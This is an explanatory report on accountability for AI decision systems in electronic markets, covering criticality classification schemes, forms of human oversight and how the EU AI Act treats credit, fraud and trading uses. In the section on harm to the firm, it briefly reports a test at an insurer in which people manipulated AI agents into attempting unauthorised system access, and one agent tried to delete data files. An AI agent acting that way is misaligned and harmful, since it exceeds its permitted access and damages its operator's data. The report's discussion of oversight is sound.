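# AI decision systems in electronic markets: criticality classes and the accountability that should match them

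## What do AI systems decide in electronic markets, and who answers for them?

In an electronic market, computer systems handle offers, matching, pricing or access. Examples include stock exchanges, lending platforms, card-payment networks, online shops with many sellers and apps that hand out delivery jobs. Much of the software in these markets follows written rules, such as matching the highest bid with the lowest offer or refusing a card after three wrong PINs. Firms now also run machine-learning models, which developers fit to past data instead of writing out every rule. An AI decision system is a machine-learning system whose output makes, or strongly shapes, a decision in a market, such as which goods a shopper sees first, who gets a loan, or when a fund sells.

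Svetlova (2022), in *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance*, points out that early trading algorithms carried out strategies people had defined, only faster, whereas newer ones can find their own strategies in the data. Regulators still define AI broadly. For *Artificial Intelligence in Capital Markets* (2025), IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, based its surveys on the OECD's definition, which covers any machine-based system that works out from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This covers credit models and chatbots, as well as many older techniques. Lim, Singh and Stobo (2025), in *Regulatory Considerations Regarding Accelerated Use of AI in Securities Markets*, note that much of what finance now labels AI has long existed as statistical modelling.

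So a reader can learn little from the label about how much harm a system could do. A simple regression can lead a lender to refuse someone a mortgage, while a large language model may only tidy the minutes of a meeting. This has led to interest in criticality classes, which group applications by the level of accountability they need given the harm they could do, whatever technique they use.

### From data to action

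A card payment shows how such a system works. When a customer pays, the bank's software gathers data on the amount, the merchant, the device and the customer's habits. A model trained on past payments, including known frauds, uses this data to estimate the probability of fraud, say 8%. The system blocks the payment if this score is above a threshold set by the bank, and lets it through if the score is below.

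The threshold contains a judgement about harm. Suppose a fraud that slips through costs *L* and a wrongly blocked payment costs *C*. If the probability of fraud is *p*, letting the payment through costs *pL* on average and blocking it costs (1 − *p*)*C*, so blocking is cheaper whenever

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

With *L* at £190 and *C* at £10, the threshold is 5% and the system blocks the payment. If the bank gives more weight to the customer's trouble and sets *C* at £30, the threshold rises to about 14% and the same payment, with the same score, goes through. If the scores are accurate, 92 of every 100 payments scored at 8% are honest, so a bank that uses the 5% threshold knows that most of the customers it blocks at that score have done nothing wrong. Someone at the bank chose that threshold, and nobody can find that choice by inspecting the model.

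Some AI systems give their output to a person instead of acting on it themselves. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, describes an assistant built by a medium-sized bank. It extracts figures from the documents of small businesses seeking loans and drafts a preliminary proposal for the credit approver. Preparation time fell from more than a day to 15 minutes. The bank put the accuracy of the extraction at "over 80%", which could leave the approver with a sizeable share of errors to catch. The tool counts as an AI decision system because its draft shapes what the approver sees, even though a person still signs.

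### Five decisions

Five examples recur throughout this report. A marketplace ranks products in its search results by how likely the shopper is to buy. A bank blocks a payment that looks like fraud. A lender scores a consumer who has applied for credit. A marketplace suspends a seller's account because a model has flagged it, perhaps for counterfeit goods. A trading algorithm chooses when to send orders to an exchange, and at what price and size.

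| Decision | Who feels it | How fast it acts | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product ranking | Sellers, whose sales depend on their position, and shoppers, who may never see the better offer | A fraction of a second, at every search | The next search can show a new order, but past sales do not come back |
| Payment-fraud block | The payer and whoever was waiting for the money | Seconds or less, while the payment is pending | Usually, by releasing or repeating the payment, unless a deadline has passed |
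| Consumer credit score | The applicant and the household | Seconds to days | The lender can reconsider, but the home or car may have gone to someone else |
| Seller suspension | The seller, its staff and buyers with open orders | At once, and it can last for weeks | The platform can restore the account, but seldom the lost trade |
| Trading algorithm | The firm, its counterparties and others who trade the same security | Often thousandths of a second or less | Rarely, since exchanges cancel completed trades only in narrow circumstances |

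How quickly a decision takes effect does not determine how easily it can be reversed. A fraud block and a stock order can both take effect before a person could read them. A phone call may reverse the block, but the firm that sent the order is generally bound by the trade. A credit decision can often wait for a second review. A seller's suspension is formally easy to reverse, but a small seller may run out of cash before anyone reads the appeal.

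The models behind these decisions vary too. The Financial Stability Board reports that several banks use neural networks or gradient boosting for credit cards and car loans. Gradient boosting adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The banks often include "alternative data" from outside the usual credit file, such as cash flow, which can help people whom older methods turned away get credit. In trading, automation is much older and more widespread than AI. Svetlova estimated that about 80% of trades were automated in 2022, with advanced AI behind only a minor part of them. Four years later, the Financial Stability Board still found little evidence of generative AI trading on its own, though firms are exploring agents that scan the news, generate signals and prepare orders.

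### Harm to the person, the firm and the market

The most visible harm falls on the person the system makes a decision about, such as a borrower who is refused, a shopper who cannot pay at the till, or a seller whose income stops. The Financial Stability Board warns that biased outcomes also generate new data, which then influence later decisions. For example, a lender that turns away a group of applicants never learns which of them would have repaid, so it cannot use its records to correct the model.

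Harm to the firm includes fraud losses, bad loans, trading losses and breaches of the law. A model trained on one kind of market may fail when conditions change, and newer systems bring new risks. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a test at a large life insurer in which people could manipulate AI agents into trying to access systems without permission; one agent tried to delete data files. A firm can manage its own risk well and still treat people badly, because its interests often conflict with theirs. In the payment example, a bank that counts only its own costs will set *C* low and block more honest customers.

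Harm to the market as a whole is harder to see because it can build up even when nobody misuses a system and no algorithm malfunctions. Svetlova describes how firms that rely on similar models and data may all sell at once and drive prices down together. A crash in New York or London can reduce the income of a Spanish farmer who has never bought a share. Much of the case for AI as a cause of such harm still rests on reasoning about what could happen. The 2010 and 2014 crashes that Svetlova discusses involved high-speed automated trading. They support the claim that interacting algorithms make a crash hard to trace better than the claim that machine learning starts one. Supervisors still take the possibility seriously. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Bank of England warned that increasingly autonomous systems could amplify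 volatility and pressures on liquidity, the ease with which people can buy and sell, when many agents respond to similar information.

### Who must answer, and to whom

The political scientist Mark Bovens gave the usual account of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which treats it as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A marketplace that publishes a page about its ranking method is being open, but it is accountable only if a seller, regulator or court can question it and its answers can lead to consequences.

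One actor may have to answer to several forums. For a lender that refuses a loan, these may include the applicant, a financial supervisor, a court and its own board. The applicant wants to know about one refusal, while the supervisor is more likely to ask about the pattern across thousands and can fine the lender or restrict its business. The model cannot be the actor, since it cannot lose a licence or pay a fine. The Financial Stability Board says plainly that institutions and individuals keep the ultimate accountability, even where machines do most of the monitoring.

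Firms often answer for AI systems that somebody else built. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) summarises a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which found that outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that UK financial firms reported in 2026. The share was 53% among systems that the firms classed as highly material, meaning important to their viability, critical operations or legal duties. In the same survey, 34% of respondents named limited transparency into external systems as a constraint on using them. Without that transparency, a firm may be unable to give the explanations it owes.

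The other difficulty is assigning responsibility for harm to the whole market. A borrower can at least name the lender, but many prudent firms may together produce a market collapse. People normally hold someone responsible for a result if that person intended it, knew of it or could control it, and Svetlova argues that such a collapse may meet none of these conditions. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands.

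Firms and regulators put accountability into practice through oversight, explanation and human review. Oversight means that people test, monitor and limit a system, and can stop it. An explanation describes how the system reached its results. It can be local (why this applicant scored 540) or global (which factors raise or lower scores overall). In human review, a person with the power to change a decision re-examines it before or after it takes effect.

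Explanation, review and monitoring cannot replace one another. A borrower may learn from an explanation that a short employment history lowered their score, but they still don't get the loan. A reviewer can grant the loan without fixing the model, which can then repeat the mistake on later applications. A team that monitors the model may catch the mistake across the whole portfolio without reopening the borrower's file.

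### Forms of human oversight

People can be more or less directly involved in an AI system's decisions. Under human-in-the-loop oversight, someone approves each decision before it takes effect. The Financial Stability Board suggests this where accuracy matters more than speed, as in approving a health insurance claim. Under human-on-the-loop oversight, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. For instance, a chatbot may handle routine questions and alert staff when a customer grows frustrated. Under human-in-command oversight, people decide how much autonomy a system gets, set its guardrails and manage its overall effect.

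The other three entries on the Board's list are closer to mechanisms than to positions. A kill switch lets a person halt a system or restrict it by degrees, and trading firms can use one to disable an algorithm. "AI-in-the-loop" means that software helps with monitoring and raises alerts for people to respond to, which firms may need as their systems multiply. Contestability, the only one of the six that the affected person can initiate, lets that person appeal a decision, such as a loan refusal that a borrower suspects was biased.

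Volume often determines which form of human oversight is practical. Reviewing a million payments a day at ten seconds each would take nearly 2,800 hours, or about 350 full working shifts. At one large bank in the Financial Stability Board's case studies, which handles millions of payments daily, an AI agent looks for new fraud patterns and proposes detection rules, and the fraud team approves every rule before it goes live. Because the team approves rules rather than individual payments, customers still need a way to object when a rule catches an honest payment. The bank's overall fraud losses fell by more than 20% in the first half of its 2026 financial year compared with the same period of 2025, though card fraud losses are not reported separately. The agent had helped write or update three quarters of the card fraud rules, and the bank credits it with part of the fall, but the size of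 that part can't be determined without a comparison group.

A person placed at the right point may still do nothing useful. The Financial Stability Board says overseers need the ability, authority and incentive to intervene, and it advises firms to investigate when overseers approve everything or constantly override the system. In its final guidance, which DIGIT covered on its release in October 2026, the Board calls for oversight in proportion to each application's risk, complexity and autonomy. The guidance is voluntary, and firms have to work out what proportionate oversight means in practice, commonly by sorting their systems into internal tiers.

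### How widely firms use these systems

The most recent detailed figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the October survey cited above on outside suppliers. DIGIT reports that 86% of the 196 responding firms used AI. The figure was 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, but the three are only roughly comparable because the mix of respondents and the scope of the survey changed.

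Of the 196 firms, 105 completed the full questionnaire, which included questions on AI agents, systems that plan and carry out several steps towards a goal. Four in five had deployed agents. The categories of use overlap:

| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support human decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with some autonomy, but need human approval for certain actions | 22% |
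| Start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

No more than 9% of firms used agents, or planned to within a year, for any one sensitive task such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers. These figures leave out decisions made by other AI systems, such as an ordinary fraud model that can block a payment. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the previous round of the survey, counted uses of AI instead of firms and found that 55% involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous.

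Adoption figures also depend heavily on which firms are surveyed. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026) summarises a global survey in which more than 80% of financial firms were adopting AI to some degree and 52% were experimenting with agents. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites an official survey from early 2025 in which only 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI, against 16% across the economy. Large firms adopt AI at more than twice the rate of small ones, so a sample with many large banks will produce a high figure. None of these figures measures how many online marketplaces use AI to rank products or suspend sellers.

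What firms do after adopting AI matters more for accountability than the adoption rate. DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms that completed the full questionnaire in the 2026 UK survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards. Only around half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems, and a similar share reviewed them periodically.

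## What makes one market application more critical than another?

A firm that can't watch all its systems equally closely has to decide which to watch most closely. Since 2019 several groups, most of them German, have proposed ways to decide based on criticality, meaning the harm an application could do in its setting. They all start from the severity of that harm, but they disagree about whether to combine this with how probable the harm is, whether the affected person can avoid it, or how soon somebody would notice it.

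### Five levels of potential harm

The German government set up the Data Ethics Commission in July 2018 to advise it on data, algorithms and AI, and received its opinion in October 2019. The opinion recommends regulating algorithmic systems according to their potential for harm, on five levels arranged as a pyramid. A system's level depends on how severe the harm could be and how likely it is.

The severity of potential harm depends on the rights at stake, such as privacy, bodily integrity or freedom from discrimination, how badly one person could suffer, and how many people could be affected. Harm to society counts separately because it may far exceed the sum of individual losses. The likelihood of harm depends on the complexity of the decision, its effects, whether anyone can reverse them, and the algorithm's role. In an "algorithm-based" decision, a person uses calculated information.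 In an "algorithm-driven" decision, the output narrows that person's real freedom to decide. An "algorithm-determined" decision takes effect without a person deciding the individual case. Software that drafts loan proposals for a human approver may start as algorithm-based and become algorithm-driven once the approver has no time to check the drafts. The operator's market power can also affect both severity and likelihood.

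| Level | Potential for harm | What the operator could face |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | Only the general quality rules for products |
| 2 | Some | A published risk assessment, labels telling people that an algorithm is in use, disclosure to supervisors, checks after launch |
| 3 | Regular or significant | In addition, approval before launch |
| 4 | Serious | In addition, a live interface for constant supervision, and publication of the model's factors, their weights and the data behind it |
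| 5 | Untenable | A complete or partial ban |

*Die KI-Empfehlungen der Datenethikkommission* (Hansen, 2021), a talk from Schleswig-Holstein's data protection authority, puts a drinks machine at level 1 and autonomous weapons at level 5. Its example for levels 2 to 4 comes from commerce and moves from dynamic pricing to personalised pricing to market power. The software may hardly change between these levels, but a personalised price can single out a buyer who will pay more, and a dominant firm's customers cannot go to another seller.

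Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, complained in its *Stellungnahme Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission* (2020) that assigning potential for harm even to a drinks machine's algorithm would lead to over-regulation. However, Level 1 of the pyramid carries no special duties, and its designers expected most systems to need no regulation. The complaint is stronger when applied to the assessment itself, since somebody still has to assess the machine to learn that it is exempt.

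A bigger weakness for practical use is that the Data Ethics Commission lists factors without weights or thresholds and leaves lawmakers to turn them into an assessment scheme. Two careful assessors could put the same credit model at level 3 and level 4, and only the one who chose level 4 would consider a live interface for the supervisor. The EU's 2021 proposal for an AI Act came with a similar-looking pyramid, but Wendehorst, a co-chair of the German body, asked in *The Commission‘s Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act* whether the proposal took enough account of economic risks such as the exploitation of consumers.

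### Harm against dependence

The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020) gives more weight to the position of the person affected by the decision. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation, and VDE, an association of electrical engineers, led the group. The report's matrix, devised by the researchers Tobias Krafft and Katharina Zweig, has two axes.

The horizontal axis is the intensity of potential harm, which covers the effect on fundamental rights and social justice, the number of people affected, and any threat to society as a whole. The vertical axis is the affected person's dependence on the decision, which has three parts. *Control* is whether a person filters the output before it takes effect, as a shopper does with recommended items. *Switchability* is whether people can change to another operator or avoid the system. *Redress* is whether they can challenge a decision,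 and how long a correction takes.

The AI Ethics Impact Group refuses to measure harm by multiplying damage by probability, because that would equate leaving home without an umbrella before a storm with the risk of a nuclear accident. As a hypothetical example, a 90% chance of losing £10 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing £9 million both give an average loss of £9. A bank can reasonably use such averages to set a fraud threshold, since it handles millions of payments and small losses even out. But a loss large enough to ruin the bank can't even out, because the bank would not survive to handle more payments.

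One recommendation algorithm can appear all over the matrix. It does little harm when it picks clothing advertisements. It matters more when it selects search results, job advertisements or election advertising, and most when it governs access to medicines or therapies. The resulting classes run from 0 to 4:

- Class 0 needs no ethics rating, and the group expects most AI systems to fall here.
- Class 1 brings an interface through which outsiders can test the system as a black box, and an account of how its output enters the decision.
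- Class 2 adds disclosure of the input data to whichever audience the regulator names. Supervisors must also be able to recalculate the operator's quality figures.
- Class 3 allows only decisions that humans can understand, which excludes many machine-learning methods.
- Class 4 allows no AI at all.

Class 3 also includes systems that people don't know about or that can work against their expectations, though neither axis measures these properties. Under a literal reading, a fraud model that runs unnoticed would belong in class 3 however little harm it did. The group also lets a developer move an application out of class 4 by redesigning it to reduce harm or dependence. By the same reasoning, a marketplace could lower the class of its suspension system by adding a fast appeal, without changing the model.

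### Judging the application in its setting

Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German network of AI experts, took up the question after the EU's 2021 proposal. *Kritikalität von KI-Systemen in ihren jeweiligen Anwendungskontexten* (Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel) traces both the pyramid and the matrix back to Krafft and Zweig. Their resemblance is therefore weak evidence that either is right. The paper argues for assessing each system in its context of use instead of relying on a list of sensitive fields, because the same system can be harmless in one context and highly critical in another.

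Their argument starts from what engineers normally do. A hazard analysis works out how a system could fail and how often, which requires a known design and reliable probabilities. With new AI systems, people often suspect harms long before they have data on them, and much of the risk comes from how users and organisations behave around the software. Heesen and colleagues therefore suggest substitutes for a true probability:

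- how many people use the system, and how often
- how long a dangerous situation lasts
- whether a user can contain it, which becomes harder when the system feeds others

According to the paper, a combination of AI systems counts as a new system and needs its own assessment. For example, if a marketplace's counterfeit score also feeds its ranking and payout software, a seller can lose their account, search position and money because of one error.

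The paper's criteria for the affected person include whether they can opt out in practice as well as in theory, since a setting that nobody understands offers little freedom. The paper also distinguishes reversing a decision inside the system from reversing its effects outside. A mistaken online order is easy to undo in both ways, by correcting the software and returning the goods.

Assessing every case individually takes time and makes the result harder to predict. The AI Ethics Impact Group wanted classification to be quick and precise enough to give companies legal certainty, and compared a rule for every scenario to a criminal code that lists a sentence for every conceivable case. Heesen and colleagues concede that fixed levels are so far workable only to a very limited extent, because nobody can yet measure the social harms well enough. They would also leave the assessment to companies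 or developers wherever the state plans no regulation, although a company that classifies its own system has a reason to choose a low class.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal government uses a scheme of this kind. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, binds federal departments that automate administrative decisions, such as who receives a benefit. A department first fills in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Answers about the project, the algorithm, the data and the effects of the decision add up to a raw impact score. Answers about consultation and safeguards add up to a mitigation score, which reduces the raw score by 15% if it reaches at least 80% of the maximum.

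The result, as a share of the maximum, sets the impact level: up to 25% is Level I, up to 50% Level II, up to 75% Level III, and anything above that Level IV. The directive describes Level I effects as reversible and brief, and Level IV effects as irreversible and perpetual. The 2019 version attached these duties, some of which later revisions changed in detail:

| Level | Notice | Explanation | Peer review | Human decision |
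|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | None | A general account of common results, for example on a web page | None | The system may decide alone |
| II | A plain-language notice on the service's website | On request, after a refusal | At least one form of expert review | The system may decide alone |
| III | Published documentation on how the system works, its training data and any audits | With every refusal | As at Level II | A person makes the final decision |
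| IV | As at Level III | With every refusal | At least two expert reviews, or publication in a peer-reviewed journal | A person makes the final decision |

A raw score of 58% means Level III, so a person must make the final decision. The deduction lowers the score to about 49%, which means Level II, so the system may decide alone. Good safeguards may well make errors rarer, but they don't make a wrong refusal any less harmful to the applicant.

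The scheme also covers a simpler case than a market scheme would. Applicants always depend heavily on the department because they can't apply to another government for a pension. In a market, dependence varies even among users of the same site, since a shopper can leave when a seller would lose too much business by leaving.

### Placing five market applications

The two-axis matrix has no numerical boundaries, so the placements below are judgements. They assume a large marketplace, an ordinary bank and a lender with several competitors.

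| Application | Potential harm | Dependence on the decision | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product ranking | Low for a shopper, moderate for a seller | Low for a shopper, high for a seller with one main outlet | 0 for shoppers, 1 or 2 for sellers |
| Payment-fraud block | Usually low, but higher for rent or medicine | Moderate: no person filters the decision, but a call can release the payment | 1 |
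| Consumer credit score | High: housing, transport and possible discrimination | Moderate: other lenders exist, though they may consult the same credit file | 2, close to 3 |
| Seller suspension | High for the seller and staff | High: it takes effect at once, and appeals can be slow | 2, or 3 if the seller has no other outlet |
| Trading algorithm | Low in a single trade, possibly very high for the market | Low: the other side chose to trade and can go elsewhere | 0 or 1 for the trading partner |

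Product ranking has two criticality classes because it affects shoppers and sellers differently. Shoppers can scroll down or try another shop, but a seller that earns most of its income on one site has no such alternative and may never learn why its sales fell. Averaging the two classes would hide the seller's problem, so it is safer to use the higher one.

The fraud block would move to a higher class if the bank had no quick way to release payments, or if its customers had no second card. If the credit score were in class 2, the lender could keep a complex model, such as one built from hundreds of small decision trees, provided that outsiders could verify its quality. In class 3, the lender might have to switch to a simpler model. A modest disagreement about how easily borrowers can find another lender could therefore determine which techniques the lender may use.

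The matrix understates how critical a trading algorithm is. A professional firm on the other side of a trade has chosen to be there, can use other venues and loses little on any one order, so its dependence is low. Yet a malfunctioning algorithm can disrupt prices for everyone. An assessor could score the algorithm high on harm, because that axis includes harm to society. But the class rises with both harm and dependence, so the firm's low dependence still lowers the algorithm's class.

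Measuring the dependence of bystanders instead would not distinguish an algorithm that trades a few hundred shares a day from one that sends a tenth of an exchange's orders. Svetlova's Spanish farmer, hurt by a distant crash, had no control over the algorithms, could not switch away from them and had nobody to appeal to. By this measure the farmer's dependence is total, however much an algorithm trades.

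### What a market adds

An assessor needs to know the *scale* of those two algorithms to tell them apart. The share of orders, loans or sales that pass through a system is a better measure of scale than the number of users, since one firm may be the only user. Scale also matters when many small systems behave alike, which an assessor cannot detect by examining only one of them.

*Speed* limits what a person can do. Heesen and colleagues point out that in high-frequency trading a learning system makes and carries out decisions too fast for its users to intervene. Speed is only half of the problem, though. If a faulty system makes *r* wrong decisions per unit of time, each doing harm *h*, and people need time *t* to notice and stop it, the total harm is roughly

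*H* = *r* × *t* × *h*.

A trading algorithm that sends 500 faulty orders a second makes 30,000 wrong decisions in a minute. A credit model that wrongly refuses 200 applicants a day makes as many in 150 days if nobody notices. The slow system can do as much damage as the fast one because its errors stay hidden for longer. Counting wrong decisions probably understates the harm from trading, since each order can move the price and prompt other traders to respond.

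*Reversibility* needs a separate look for each person affected, since a platform that restores a seller's account does not bring back the lost customers.

The *ability to switch provider* depends on market structure, which is why the Data Ethics Commission counts market power and the AI Ethics Impact Group counts monopoly as factors in criticality. Even where there are many lenders, a borrower who has been refused has little choice if all of them rely on the same bureau's score.

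### Can one score combine them?

Suppose an assessor gives each application 0 to 4 points on five dimensions, with more points for greater concern. The points below are rough and serve only to test ways of adding them up.

| | Severity for one person | Speed | Difficulty of reversal | Scale | Difficulty of switching | Average | Highest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product ranking | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2.4 | 4 | 32 |
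| Fraud block | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2.2 | 4 | 24 |
| Credit score | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.4 | 3 | 54 |
| Seller suspension | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2.8 | 4 | 108 |
| Trading algorithm | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2.4 | 4 | 0 |

Averaging the scores ranks product ranking, credit scoring and trading equally, although a borrower may need an appeal while a trading algorithm needs limits that work before anyone can react. Taking the highest score puts credit scoring last, because every other application scores 4 on something, even if only on speed. Multiplying the scores gives the trading algorithm zero, because it scores zero for how hard it is for counterparties to go elsewhere. Different weights would also change the order, and the data can't show which weights are right, because that depends on how much a household losing its home matters compared with a disorderly market.

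The AI Ethics Impact Group faced the same difficulty with its ethics label, a separate tool that grades a system on values such as privacy and transparency. It preferred minimum requirements to averages, as in water testing, where a bad phosphate level lowers the overall rating whatever the salt level. The group did not apply this rule to its matrix, but the same reasoning applies there. Heesen and colleagues likewise want assessors to give each risk factor its own level before they judge the whole.

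A bank with hundreds of models needs to decide which to examine first, and a single class based on a rough total may be good enough for that. To choose safeguards, the assessor needs the separate scores, because applications with the same total can fail in quite different ways.

### Adding detectability

*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, October 2025) proposes choosing the form of human oversight directly from the level of risk. It adapts a grid from an engineering standard for medical devices. One side of the grid is the model's influence, meaning how much weight its output carries compared with other evidence. The other is the consequence of a wrong decision, which depends on the severity of the harm, its probability, and whether anyone would detect the error before it did damage.

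Risk is high when influence and consequence are both high, medium when one is high and the other low, and low when both are low. The proposal assigns human-on-the-loop monitoring to low and medium risk, human-in-the-loop approval to medium and medium-high risk, and human-in-command oversight to high risk. Medium risk is therefore assigned two forms of oversight, and the proposal does not specify which applies.

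Detectability is a useful addition for markets because it helps determine *t* in the formula above. Customers whose cards stop working tend to complain within minutes, but a lender seldom learns which refusals were wrong, and a seller ranked low in search results may not suspect an error. Credit scoring and product ranking therefore deserve more attention than their speed or the complaints they draw would suggest.

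The proposal is less reliable as a guide to the form of oversight. Kandikatla and Radeljić find monitoring acceptable for fraud detection. For credit approval, they recommend human-in-the-loop review in their general discussion, but in their worked example they rate the same use as high risk and require human-in-command oversight, with a loan officer making the final decision. They illustrate the scheme with three cases, on loans, student performance and hospital appointments, but do not test whether the recommended oversight reduces errors. They also do not say how to combine severity, probability and detectability into a single rating of low, medium or high, which is the same problem as before.

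A large trading algorithm would rate as high risk because its output is the decision, and an error could spread before anyone detected it. Kandikatla and Radeljić want AI at this level to serve strictly as decision support. The Financial Stability Board has a broader idea of human command, in which people set a system's autonomy and guardrails. No trader can approve orders that leave every few thousandths of a second, so the firm would have to slow its trading to human speed or have people decide earlier, when they set the limits within which the algorithm may trade.

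## Which market applications do AI laws single out as high-risk?

Lawmakers have mostly written lists of high-risk uses rather than scoring applications on several dimensions. A firm whose use is on the list takes on a fixed set of duties.

The best-known list is in the EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act bans a few practices, imposes heavy duties for "high-risk" systems, requires transparency for some others, such as chatbots, and does not regulate the rest. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas including employment, law enforcement and essential services. Market applications qualify mainly under Annex III.

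The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a system's class depends on its intended purpose, which the provider defines. The provider is the firm that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer is the firm that uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both provider and deployer.

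Adding a human approver can lower a system's class in the AI Ethics Impact Group's matrix, but it does not take the system off the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Human oversight is one of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

### Credit, insurance and work

Annex III includes systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or set their credit scores. The legislators' reasons, given in the Act's recitals, are that these scores can determine access to money, housing, electricity and telephone services, and can perpetuate old patterns of discrimination. A credit bureau's model is covered even when another firm makes the decision. Credit scoring is normally high-risk but not banned. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the ban on "social scoring" does not apply to lenders that use relevant financial data and avoid unjustified or disproportionate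 treatment.

The boundaries of the credit entry are less obvious:

- A model that scores only companies is outside, even when the owner personally backs the company's loan.
- Mortgages, ordinary loans and credit-card limits are inside. Premium credit cards, travel loans and credit for margin trading (buying securities with borrowed money) are outside, because the European Commission does not consider them essential.
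- A system that only sets the interest rate is outside, even if it uses a credit score. One that assesses the borrower and sets the rate in a single process is inside.

The draft is hard to apply to sole traders. It counts them as natural persons, but in one of its examples, a system that scores the owner of an unincorporated business falls outside the high-risk list because it uses only business data. These owners are usually personally liable for the business's debts, so a refused business loan may affect the household as much as a refused consumer loan.

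The insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, which legislators included because errors can lead to financial exclusion and discrimination. It does not cover car or home insurance, or systems that handle health insurance claims, although wrongly rejecting a large claim could cost a patient far more than a higher premium.

The employment entry covers hiring, promotion and dismissal, as well as systems that monitor workers or allocate tasks based on their behaviour. It also covers self-employed people who work through platforms. One of the Commission's examples is a tutoring platform that suspends tutors for a month when their score stays below 4 out of 5 for three weeks, and permanently closes their accounts if low ratings persist. Another is a ride-hailing platform that cuts the pay of drivers with poor ratings. A system that assigns deliveries to the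 nearest courier would generally fall outside the entry, but one that withholds delivery slots from couriers who often decline jobs would be high-risk.

### What the European list leaves out

The credit entry makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. Legislators wrote in the recitals that these systems should not count as high-risk, but gave little explanation. Under the draft guidelines, the exception applies if fraud detection is the system's main purpose, even if its output later feeds into a credit assessment. If a fraud model wrongly flags an applicant, they could therefore be refused a loan because of a system that is exempt from the high-risk rules. The insurance entry has no such exception, so an insurer cannot take a pricing model off the list by adding a fraud check to it.

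Of the five applications in this report, only the consumer credit score is clearly high-risk:

| Application | Status under the draft guidelines | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Product ranking | Not high-risk | No entry covers the ranking of goods |
| Payment-fraud block | Not high-risk | It does not assess whether someone can repay a debt |
| Consumer credit score | High-risk | The credit entry names it |
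| Seller suspension | Not high-risk for a company, uncertain for a sole trader | The employment entry covers people who provide services through platforms |
| Trading algorithm | Not high-risk | It evaluates no person, and no entry covers trading |

Whether a model that suspends sellers counts as high-risk can depend on the wording. A tutor and a potter who works alone may both earn their whole income on one platform, and a similar model may suspend both. The tutor clearly provides a service, but the potter sells goods. The draft also mentions other self-employed people in a position comparable to workers. That group might include the potter, but none of the draft's examples makes this clear.

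Retail pricing is not listed either. In a footnote to the ride-hailing example, the Commission accepts that a system may set prices for customers without becoming high-risk if it does not influence working conditions such as pay. A model that sets passenger fares would therefore become high-risk if it also set the driver's share.

In 2023, the European Parliament proposed adding the recommendation systems of the largest social media platforms to Annex III. The final Act left them out, and even the proposal would not have covered product search ranking.

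The recitals do not explain why securities trading was left out. One likely explanation is that Annex III protects health, safety and fundamental rights, which a disorderly market does not clearly threaten. Another is that the EU already had separate rules for trading algorithms. The omission does not mean that legislators judged trading harmless.

### The exemption for minor tasks

Some systems on the list do little to shape a decision. *Article 6*, as the European Commission publishes it, exempts a system if its provider intends it to do one of four things:

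1. perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed folders
2. improve the result of work that a person has already finished
3. detect departures from past patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
4. prepare for an assessment, for example by finding the relevant rules

Meeting one condition is enough, and the provider does not separately assess whether the system is dangerous. But the European Commission wants the conditions read narrowly. A tool that ranks documents as useful or less useful makes a value judgement, so its task is not narrow and procedural. A tool that recommends an outcome in a particular case is not merely preparatory.

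Suppose the bank assistant described earlier handled consumer loans. Extracting figures from documents might qualify for the exemption on its own, but drafting a proposal that recommended approval would not. Splitting the assistant into two programs would not change this, because the Commission assesses linked components together when their joint output materially influences a decision. It applies the same rule to AI agents that work together.

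The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things such as their economic situation, reliability or behaviour. Consumer credit scoring does this, so a lender cannot exempt its scoring model, however small a part the score plays in the decision. The exemption is more useful for supporting tools, such as one that detects duplicate documents.

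Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify. They must document their reasoning before the system goes into use, register the system in an EU database, and show the assessment to national authorities on request. Supervisors can check these records, but a provider that wrongly believes its system was never on the list would see no reason to register it.

### What high-risk status requires

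The duties fall on both the provider and the deployer. For a credit model, the main ones are:

| Subject | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life | Monitor the system, and suspend its use and report if it presents a serious risk |
| Data | Use relevant, sufficiently representative data and look for bias | Keep input data relevant and representative, where the deployer controls them |
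| Records | Write technical documentation and build in automatic logging | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
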